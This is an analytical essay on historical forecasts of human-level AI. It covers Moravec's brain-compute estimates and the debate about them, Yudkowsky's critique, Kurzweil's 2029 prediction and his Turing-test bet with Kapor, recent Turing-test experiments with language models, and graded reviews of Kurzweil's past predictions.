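Moravec also observed in the 1998 paper that the best way to write a program depended on the speed of the computer. At 1 MIPS, small, hand-tuned programs worked best. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that automatic learning set the numbers better than programmers did. Programs for reading print and recognizing speech had switched to learning during the previous decade. Sphinx II, a speech recognition system from Carnegie Mellon, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

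Moravec thought biology supported the same conclusion. An insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of its 100,000 neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so most of the wiring has to come from experience.

Moravec wanted big factory computers to train robots, because people can copy one robot's learning into another, which they cannot do with animals. If a robot has the 10^14 operations per second that he equated with a brain, a factory computer a thousand times as powerful has 10^17. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, some 300,000 times as many as it took to train the image classifier ResNet-152. Moravec did not make this calculation, and he did not ask who would pay for such a computer before the robots had started to sell.

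### The commentary of 1998

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published the paper, also published several weeks of comments on it, most of which Moravec answered within a day. Hanson asked the hardest questions, and wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales. Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed limited them, and had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew. The examples therefore came from the fields where Moravec's thesis was most likely to hold, and gave little evidence about the rest of AI.

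Moravec replied that McCarthy and other founders of the field had made "a giant mistake" by trying to skim off the conscious surface of human thought. Most human cleverness is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed the concession and asked whether people would also gather those terabytes fast enough to keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not directly answer. He repeated that computer power set the pace of progress under current circumstances, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the experiments and the data. But he agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given, say, 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second. This was his own figure for the human brain, so by his account a brain-equivalent computer would not be enough to produce AI.

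Hanson's distinction turned out to be less sharp than either man assumed. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of text, so a developer with enough compute can also obtain a great deal of knowledge, if people have already written it down.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. Evolution has optimised it heavily, its structure is repetitive, and it has to be thin and flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in much more computing power. He also thought that Moravec should have scaled by neurons. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But scaling by those ratios gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so if he was right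 about neurons, Moravec's figure was too large.

Sandberg's other calculation does support a higher number, 10^16 operations per second, which is a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons and assumed that each connects to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. He then allowed 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal.

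Moravec defended basing his estimate on volume because a large neuron uses as much of an animal's resources as two neurons half its size, so evolution should maximise the computation in each cubic centimetre, however many cells that takes. He rejected counting signals because a structure can do a lot of switching to produce a small result. He admitted that he might have overestimated the brain's computing power, since vision is so important that evolution may have made the retina unusually efficient. He might also have underestimated it, since the need to keep the retina thin and transparent may have limited the retina's efficiency.

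The method is less vulnerable to the objection that neurons are complicated inside. One commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that structures within each cell might take part in the computation and raise the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the retina as a whole achieves rather than from neurons, and that this already includes the work of everything inside its cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody yet suspects.

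In another reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning than neural nets seemed "much superior for robots". He reasoned that the brain's components are slow, so it has to use great masses of them at once in a few steps, whereas a robot's fast processors can work through long sequences. He applied similar reasoning when the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested adding specialised, reprogrammable hardware to ordinary computers. Moravec agreed that such hardware sometimes helped, as with graphics, but thought the advantage might be fleeting. Developers later trained large neural networks mostly on graphics processors and their descendants. Moravec foresaw that machines would learn from examples on very large computers, but he was wrong about the kinds of program and chip that AI would use in the 2020s.

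### What more money would have bought

Moravec also answered Hanson's point about firing most AI researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He estimated that moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given each researcher there a hundred times the computing power, a gain of about seven years, but that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, giving even the reduced budget to 1% of the researchers would have sped up progress.

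Moravec built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation provides 100 MIPS in year 1, the cost of computer power halves every year, and AI with full human performance needs 10^8 MIPS. A thousand researchers would have to wait for a millionfold improvement, or about twenty annual doublings. Each doubling of spending per person shortens the wait by one year.

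| Researchers | Yearly computer budget for each | Year of full AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

The model allows a more extreme case that Moravec did not consider. The ten researchers' machines cost $100 million a year in total. If the researchers shared a single $100 million machine instead, they would start with a thousand times the power of a workstation and reach the target in about year 10, at no extra cost.

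Moravec did not believe the forecast in the last line of his table. The model gives the year the hardware is sufficient and assumes the remaining researchers make every necessary discovery by then. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years. He attributed the rapid progress of information technology to contributions from hundreds of thousands of workers, many of which came by luck, and wrote that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded, few applications would be worth $10 million a year, so the public might wait several more years for a result it could afford.

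Hanson replied that the model still needed a production function, an equation that relates the rate of successful trials to the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Without one, he said, the model might imply that everyone should stop work now and that someone should hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough.

A reader named David Villa asked why not spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI is possible. Moravec answered that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that governments were about as interested in AI as they had been in atomic physics before the war. He was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" and saw no point in campaigning for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner. He was wrong about the spending, as private companies have since put far more than that into single training runs,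 though only after smaller models had shown that people would pay for the results.

### Did Moravec predict strong AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known AI risk thinkers, presents Moravec in his dialogue as the first of several people who made the same mistake. In the opening, set in 1988, the character called Moravec announces that the world will have strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". By strong AI, Yudkowsky means what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's general mental abilities. The character estimates that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, expects supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and concludes that AI will arrive when they do. Scott Alexander repeated the claim in a 2022 essay, quoted on the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, and presented the forecast as a failure.

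Several readers of the dialogue objected. Christiano called the reading uncharitable and thought it rested on the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which describes hardware. His impression was that Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Jacob Cannell accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man. He pointed to an earlier comment whose writer took the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", on page 68 of *Mind Children*, to mean human-level machines by 2028.

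The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed the book to check, and reported in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue that the forty-year forecast was for human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer. The nearest thing he found to a date for the machines themselves came two pages later, where Moravec describes the robot that "will work alongside us in half a century", or by about 2038. Moravec expected its reasoning to be astonishingly better than a person's, and its perception and movement to be probably comparable.

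Moravec's dated statements, side by side, look like this:

| Written | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | the same for $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1988 | robots that far outreason people and match them in perception and movement | about 2038 |
| 1998 | robots with a lizard's perception and movement | by 2010 |
| 1998 | "AI", in his reply to Villa | around 2020 |
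| 1998 | 10^14 operations per second in home computers | before 2030 |
| 1998 | machines that match people at everything, including social skills | within about fifty years |

Nothing here supports 2010 as Moravec's date for strong AI. He forecast only the supercomputer and a robot on a par with a lizard by then. His other writings also count against that date. In 1998 he wrote that the supercomputers of the following decade would be powerful enough for strong AI but that nobody would use them for it. In his funding model, ten researchers with $10 million machines reach the target in year 14, which is 2011 if year 1 is 1998. That scenario is close to the one in the dialogue, but Moravec explained why he expected those researchers to fail.

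Yudkowsky replied to the critics that Moravec might have revised his forecast between the books, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. But the 1988 sentence already gives both prices and both dates, and Moravec recalled in 2004 that even an AI supercomputer had seemed unlikely to him by the mid-1980s, before he wrote *Mind Children*.

Moravec made the misreading easy. He opened the 1998 paper by claiming that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and a reader who takes that literally will expect AI as soon as someone buys a big enough computer. On his 2004 page, he says he will explain when he had expected "human level robotic intelligence", but then gives dates for computers.

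The 2028 reading is closer to the text but still treats a hardware date as a date for AI. The most defensible summary is that he expected ordinary buyers to have brain-equivalent compute by the end of the 2020s, and robots as capable as people perhaps ten years later. A chapter of *Robot* lays out four decades of robot development, also ending at about 2040, and Gwern gives the same year as Moravec's date for human-level AI. "AI around 2020" does not fit these dates, but it is a passing remark in a reply to a reader. A forecast of human-level AI by 2010 would by now have clearly failed, while 2028 and 2038 are still in the future.

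### Whether hardware can date AI at all

Yudkowsky's main objection does not depend on the year. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he describes the arrival of AGI as the product of three things. One is how much compute is available over time, which people can graph. Another is how quickly knowledge of algorithms and cognition advances, which is much harder to measure. The last is a function that gives the compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and about that, he writes, "we know almost nothing". AGI becomes possible when

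compute available in year t ≥ compute required, given what people know in year t

Moravec carefully plotted how much compute would be available and used the brain as a fixed value for how much AGI would need. Yudkowsky argues that the compute needed falls as people learn more, from an unknown starting level and at an unknown rate. The brain shows how much compute evolution's design uses, but the first AGI could need much less or much more. He compares Moravec to someone who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there.

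He also compares compute with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He says the argument from equal compute is just as absurd, because brains and computers use operations as differently as they use energy. This goes too far, because compute limits what any program can work out in a given time, and Moravec had a record of chess, vision and speech programs that improved as they got more of it. But that record doesn't show how much compute a program needs to match a human, which a forecaster needs to know.

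Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec reasonably replies that the error may be too small to matter. If hardware doubles every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky rejects this because he sees no reason to centre the range on the brain.

Some of the best evidence on the size of the error from ignoring software comes from chess. Christiano reported a comparison between Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, and an engine from about twenty years later. The newer software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. So the compute required fell as knowledge grew, as Yudkowsky says. A factor of fifty is between five and six doublings, or about eight years at Moravec's eighteen months per doubling. But Christiano also found that software mattered far more for matching the best programs of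 2015, because nobody can run the old programs on enough hardware to catch up. A forecaster who ignored software would have been off by years for 1995-level play and might have missed 2015-level play altogether.

The objection is sound as a warning about precision. Moravec could not have known from the retina whether human-level AI would come in 2020 or 2050, and his remark about other bottlenecks suggests that he partly recognized this. The objection is less persuasive as a reason to discard the estimate. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had called the method a trick that never works without naming a method that had worked better. He also thought that Moravec's 1988 view looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's view ten years later.

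In the dialogue, Yudkowsky quotes a forecast he wrote as a teenager in 1999, that the most realistic date for an AI able to improve itself beyond human control was 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He objects to treating his early mistakes as proof that nobody can do better. In August 2000 the writer Damien Broderick remarked on a mailing list that Moravec's date had been 2030 in *Mind Children* and 2040 in *Robot*, and that he now seemed to have delayed it by another decade. In *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*, Yudkowsky (2000) disputed neither date and joked that it all balanced out, because he had moved his own estimate from 2030 to 2020 to 2010.

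## Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029

Moravec gave later dates for humanlike machines as he wrote more books. Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read print, recognise speech and imitate musical instruments, chose 2029 as his date in 1999 and has kept to it ever since. However, he has described what will happen in 2029 in several ways, and he has changed his estimate of the brain's compute by a factor of at least a hundred.

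### The wording of the forecast

Kurzweil has usually tied the forecast to the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a section of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil doubted that there would be a single day on which a machine passed. He imagined a news story in which a laboratory announces success and experts complain that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time.

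He therefore described progress in levels. In 1990 programs could already match people at narrow tasks such as chess or diagnosing certain illnesses, and he expected people to rely on such programs widely by about 2000. He thought reports of a machine that "arguably passes the full Turing test" would begin in the following decade, and that people would argue about them for several decades more. At the last level, the one Turing had in mind, no reasonable person familiar with the field would doubt that computers can pass. Kurzweil expected this "sometime between 2020 and 2070". The year 2020 was only the early end of his range, and he had chosen 2029 by 1999, but History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* gives his 1990 date as about 2020 and has him revising it to 2029 by 2005.

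Kurzweil made this forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s", which would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", as quoted in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, Kurzweil answered that he had consistently said 2029. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates the prediction as an AI that can communicate by text "indistinguishably from a human". An essay he wrote for Scientific American was more ambitious, predicting machines with "the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills", including physical movement, within a quarter of a century.

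Kurzweil's 2024 book sets a high bar for passing the Turing test. A machine that instantly solved any mathematics problem would give itself away, so it would have to hide some of its abilities. Kurzweil concludes that a machine able to pass would "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". In June 2024, however, he gave a lower bar for artificial general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, had read an interview with Kurzweil as pushing the date back to about 2032. Marcus (2024) reports that Kurzweil wrote to correct him, saying that he still expected artificial general intelligence by 2029 and still defined it as AI that can do "any cognitive task an educated human can". Kurzweil added that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

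| When | What Kurzweil expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | nobody informed doubts that computers can pass the Turing test | 2020–2070 |
| 1999 | a computer passes the Turing test | by 2029 |
| 2005 | a computer passes, showing intelligence indistinguishable from a person's | by the end of the 2020s |
| 2013 | a working artificial brain | 2029 |
| 2024, book | a computer passes, with abilities far beyond the best people in most fields | by 2029 |
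| 2024, email | AI does any cognitive task an educated person can | by 2029 |

A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a program might do an accountant's work well but seem obviously a machine to a judge, or it might fool a judge but be unable to finish a week-long project. Kurzweil treats the achievements as arriving together, but anyone grading his forecast must first choose one. The email's definition is the clearest for comparing his forecast of human-level AI with other people's, because it concerns the work a machine can do.

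Kurzweil's date was unusually early whichever definition is used. He told Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that Stanford held a conference on his 1999 book, attended by about a thousand people. He said they agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but their average estimate was a hundred years and nobody else said thirty. This is his own recollection, but it fits what Moravec reported in 1998, that many experienced AI researchers preferred estimates of a few centuries to a few decades.

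### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast is based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the 2024 book, he says this law is that information technologies tend to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new chips. He regards Moore's law as one instance of a longer trend that held before the transistor and will continue when transistors can shrink no further.

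His main evidence is a graph of price-performance from 1939 to 2023. Each point shows the most computations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy in a programmable computer of the time. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points lie roughly on such a line, even as computers moved from electrical relays to transistors to integrated circuits. Moravec made much the same case with a graph in the 1980s.

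Kurzweil told Science Friday that the price-performance of computing had risen from 0.000007 computations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion at the time of the interview. He described this as a 75-quadrillionfold gain, but the two figures give about 19 quadrillion, a difference of only two doublings. His 2024 book includes several other comparisons, which together show how fast price-performance has doubled in different periods.

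| Period | Gain in compute per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2024 | 19 quadrillion | 19 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion | 19 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 | 16 months |

This steady growth is a problem for Kurzweil's claim of acceleration, because he had argued that growth was faster than exponential, with the doubling time itself getting shorter. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year. If price-performance had doubled every year from 2005 to 2023, a dollar would have bought about 260,000 times as much compute at the end as at the start. By his own figures, it bought 11,200 times as much. Growth did speed up a little, but far less than he expected.

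In the same response, Kurzweil wrote that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 rate. He seems to have added 20 + 40 + 80, which applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth growth at the same rate gives about 100 years. Neither number can be checked, because technical change in general has no unit of measurement, whereas price-performance does.

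Kurzweil's 2005 book dates the Singularity, his name for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence enormously, to 2045. This forecast depends more on acceleration than any other in the book. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers. That adds 10^26 computations per second each year, about as much as all living human brains perform. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 computations per second, and one year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. For this to happen, the computation that $1,000 buys must double thirty times in about thirteen years, or once every five months. AI Impacts found no clear reason why the threshold should be a billion times the capacity of all human brains, rather than the equal capacity reached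 in the early 2030s.

The 2029 date needs much less from the law. Steady exponential growth, continued for thirty years, was enough for most of it.

### From neurons to operations per second

Moravec estimated the brain's compute by scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil's 1999 book counted parts instead. He took 100 billion neurons, gave each one an average of 1,000 connections, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

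10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's figure of 10^14. Most of the difference comes from his assumption of 200 signals a second, which is close to the fastest that many neurons can fire. Most neurons fire far less often, and Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's compute used averages of one a second or lower. At one a second, Kurzweil's formula gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil called his number conservatively high, and in a forecast of when hardware will suffice, it is safer to overestimate the requirement than to underestimate it.

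In 2005 Kurzweil relied more on a method close to Moravec's. He estimated the brain's compute from the compute used by programs that imitated parts of it, such as the early stages of hearing, and he also cited Moravec's work on the retina. This gave estimates of around 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, which he rounded up to 10^16 to be cautious. AI Impacts' figure of 10^26 for all of humanity also works out to about 10^16 per person. For a simulation that copied the behaviour of every connection in detail, he allowed another factor of a thousand, or 10^19.

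His 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* used yet another unit, a module of neurons in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the neocortex consists of some 300 million copies of this module, each with about 100 neurons, and that each copy learns to recognise a pattern. The book assumes that each module needs 3,000 calculations per cycle and runs 100 cycles a second, which comes to about 10^14 calculations a second for the whole neocortex.

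In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that "about a trillion calculations per second" (10^12) would be enough. This is hard to take literally. At 135 billion computations per second per dollar, a $1,000 computer would have had 135 times that power by then, and at his doubling time of sixteen months it would have reached 10^12 in about 2014. The remark makes more sense if he meant a trillion per second *for each dollar*, or 10^15 for $1,000, which his curve would reach around 2028.

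| Year | How Kurzweil arrived at it | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | neurons × connections × rate of firing | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2005 | scaling up from imitated brain regions, then rounding up | 10^16 |
| 2012 | modules of the neocortex × calculations × cycles | 10^14 |
| 2024 | spoken remark, basis not given | 10^12, or perhaps 10^15 |

Between 1999 and 2012, Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain fell by a factor of 200, which is between seven and eight doublings. With hardware doubling every sixteen months, a date calculated from hardware should have moved forward by about ten years. His forecast stayed at 2029, so the hardware calculation did not determine the date.

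### Nine years for the software

In the Scientific American essay, Kurzweil forecast hardware and software separately. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by about 2020, and people to have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence by 2029. By then, an average personal computer would have the processing power of a thousand brains.

The thousand-fold surplus makes the 2029 forecast fairly safe against mistakes about the brain, since Kurzweil could have underestimated the necessary compute by a factor of a thousand and still have had enough. But Moravec estimated that a personal computer in 1997 ran at only a little over 100 MIPS, or 10^8 instructions per second. To reach 2 × 10^16 by 2020, that speed had to double every ten months for twenty-three years, faster than any rate on Kurzweil's own graph. Kurzweil's 2005 book removed most of the surplus by projecting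 that $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, enough for ten brains, but it kept the 2029 date.

Kurzweil was therefore mainly forecasting how long the software would take. He granted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". Moravec relied on roboticists' trial and error to produce the software, whereas Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to supply the design. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he forecast that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain by 2029 and build a machine based on the result. He wrote in 2005 that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that databases of brain measurements were growing as fast.

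Kurzweil showed that data about the brain were growing exponentially and inferred that understanding of the brain would too. AI Impacts identified this inference as the weak step in his argument, and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was among those who disputed it. Kurzweil never measured understanding or related its pace to calendar dates, so his argument gives no reason to choose 2029 over 2019 or 2059.

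Kurzweil's date has so far held up better than his reasoning. Today's AI systems came from training neural networks, not from scanning brains. Kurzweil's 2024 book explains this mostly through hardware. He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network called the Perceptron, in 1964, and hearing from him that more layers would fix its failures. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tested the idea. Kurzweil compares early neural networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which were sound ideas that had to wait for better materials. Moravec had similarly argued in 1976 that aircraft had to wait for powerful engines. Kurzweil did favor the right family of methods. In 2002 he wrote that the strength of human intelligence was pattern recognition and that future AI "certainly won't be using expert system techniques", the hand-written rules that had dominated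 the 1980s.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet against a prediction by Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) was the first bet on Long Bets, a site where the Long Now Foundation hosts public wagers on the distant future. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

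Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued mainly from human experience. He wrote that people have bodies, senses and feelings, that much of their conversation is about these, and that most of what they know about them has never been written down and could not be put into words. He understood Kurzweil to be planning to feed a machine scanned books, and thought the result would be something like an idiot savant, which a judge could spot by asking about ordinary human life. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT college-entrance test or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could hardly imagine one creative enough to survive a long conversation with "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

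Kapor also disputed the premise that the brain is a kind of computer. Earlier generations had compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the computer metaphor to be replaced too. He argued that hormones regulate emotion, that emotion regulates thought, and that scientists knew very little about how this worked.

Kurzweil conceded that most experience is not book learning and called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies, would learn from dealing with people, and could watch enormous amounts of human interaction online. He thought the hormone system far simpler and slower than the nervous system, so it would add little to the task. On consciousness, he argued that the test measures behaviour, so a machine only needs to model itself and others well enough to behave as a reflective person does. He also accepted that a machine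 would need to invent a life story and defend it, which is harder than defending a true one. An AI would therefore have to surpass human intelligence to pass, and he was betting that one would.

The rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are much stricter than Turing's sketch. Each bettor, or someone he names, sits on a three-person committee, and these two choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know even by reputation. Each judge holds a two-hour text conversation with each of the three foils and with the computer, so one trial takes twenty-four hours of conversation. A session has at least three trials.

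Each judge talks to the computer and three human foils for two hours each. The computer must then meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1, least human, to 4, most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils. For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, its median is 3, and it meets the second condition if the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1.

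The rules don't specify how many of the three or more trials the computer must win, which could matter a great deal. The committee would presumably decide. Any committee member can call a session before 2029 if he finds the money, and the foundation must hold the last one in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

The bet remains open in late 2026. Kurzweil said in 2024 that a machine would probably pass the test before 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters have put his chance of winning at 85% in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question open since May of that year. On a related Metaculus question, about when an AI will first pass a long test with informed and hostile judges, the median answer was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to the end of 2033.

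### What the Turing-test experiments found

In 2014 contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet. He posted a transcript of his own conversation with the program to show how poor it was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he did not claim victory and expected a long period of dubious claims, much as he had predicted in 1990.

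Language models have since produced much better results. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the most cited experiment in 2025 and reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The 284 participants, a mix of students and online recruits, each took part in several rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a human would be chosen half the time.

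OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds when the researchers instructed it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than the actual human. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the same instructions, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Without the character, GPT-4.5 won 36%, LLaMa-3.1 won 38%, and GPT-4o won 21%. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, won 23%.

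The character mattered more than the choice of model, which is consistent with Kurzweil's point that a machine has to hide what it can do. An assistant that answers everything promptly and in complete paragraphs is easy to recognize as a machine.

Earlier experiments used easier designs. In a study published in 2024, Jones and Bergen had people talk for five minutes to one partner, human or machine. The participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. In 2023 Daniel Jannai and colleagues at AI21 Labs put the test online as a game called *Human or Not?*, with two-minute chats. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. They guessed correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% of those where the partner was a bot.

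| | Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Kapor–Kurzweil rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, shared by two chats | 2 hours per candidate |
| Judges | members of the public | members of the public | students and online recruits | three people whom the committee selects |
| Judge's task | human or machine? | human or machine? | which of two is human? | verdict on each of four, and a ranking |
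| Best machine | judges right in 60% of bot games | 54% judged human | 73% chosen as human | no session yet |

None of these experiments settles the bet, mainly because their conversations were too short. Interrogators in the 2025 study spent about two and a half minutes on each partner, and a typical round ran to about eight messages. A judge under the bet's rules has two hours with each candidate, which is enough to return to an earlier subject and check for contradictions, teach the candidate a game and see how it plays, or question it closely about bodies and places, Kapor's favourite topics. The judges would also be different, because Kapor's side helps choose them and he wants people who know how such programs fail.

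If each judge in the bet independently had a 73% chance of calling the machine human, at least two of the three would do so about 82% of the time. With a 54% chance, at least two would do so 56% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because choosing between two partners is a different task from judging one, and the chance could be far lower after two hours. They also don't cover the ranking.

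Kapor predicted, against Kurzweil, that a machine trained on text would lack the unwritten knowledge of human life that a judge can probe. In the experiments, models trained mainly on text held up for several minutes of casual conversation, including about feelings and everyday life. So people have written down more of that knowledge than Kapor supposed, or at least enough for a model to get through a short chat.

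### How Kurzweil's other forecasts scored

Kurzweil made many other dated predictions, which offer some check on his judgement. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, who researched AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 and 2019. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers marked 172 statements about 2009 as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Another group, recruited through the site Youtopia, graded them separately and more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors, who returned 3,078 judgements, about 29 per statement.

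| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

The assessors called half of the statements for 2019 plainly false. They were unanimous on only five, all of which they marked false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

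In 2010, Kurzweil scored his own predictions and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct. His list differs slightly from the one Armstrong's volunteers graded, because he also drew on his other books, but the scoring rules explain much of the gap between the two tallies. Kurzweil's 127 include 115 predictions he considered entirely correct and 12 he called "essentially correct", which he expected to come true within a year or two of the date. He rated another 17 partially correct and admitted that three were wrong. Armstrong's volunteers had to judge each prediction by the state of the world in the stated year. A reader who commented on the results gave the example of solar power, which Kurzweil had predicted would become competitive around 2010. Spain reached that point in 2012, so a strict grader would mark the prediction false, but Kurzweil would not.

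The grades given to Kurzweil's predictions depend heavily on how the grader reads ordinary words. One volunteer noticed that Kurzweil seemed to use "common" for anything on sale, whatever its price, and "typical" for anything that surprises nobody. Kurzweil also counted a computer with several processor cores as several computers, which makes a prediction that people will own many computers easier to mark as true. Generous and strict readers can honestly disagree about vague statements, and Armstrong's assessors split almost evenly between "true" and "false" on some predictions.

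The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, one false and one true, though the true one took little foresight. Elsewhere, several statements depend on the same assumption, so one mistake about hardware can count as four failures instead of one. Splitting can therefore raise or lower the score, and neither man's percentage means much without the list of predictions behind it.

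Two predictions show how sensitive the scores are to the date. Kurzweil said that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019, but the pandemic made them true for a while in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had not wanted to use it that way.

Armstrong judged the results for 2009 respectable. Even 30% is a good rate for specific claims ten years ahead, and he strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse, though he had no comparison group to prove it. He rightly criticised Kurzweil's self-assessment, because grading one's own vague predictions is a poor test of them, even with generous allowance for timing.

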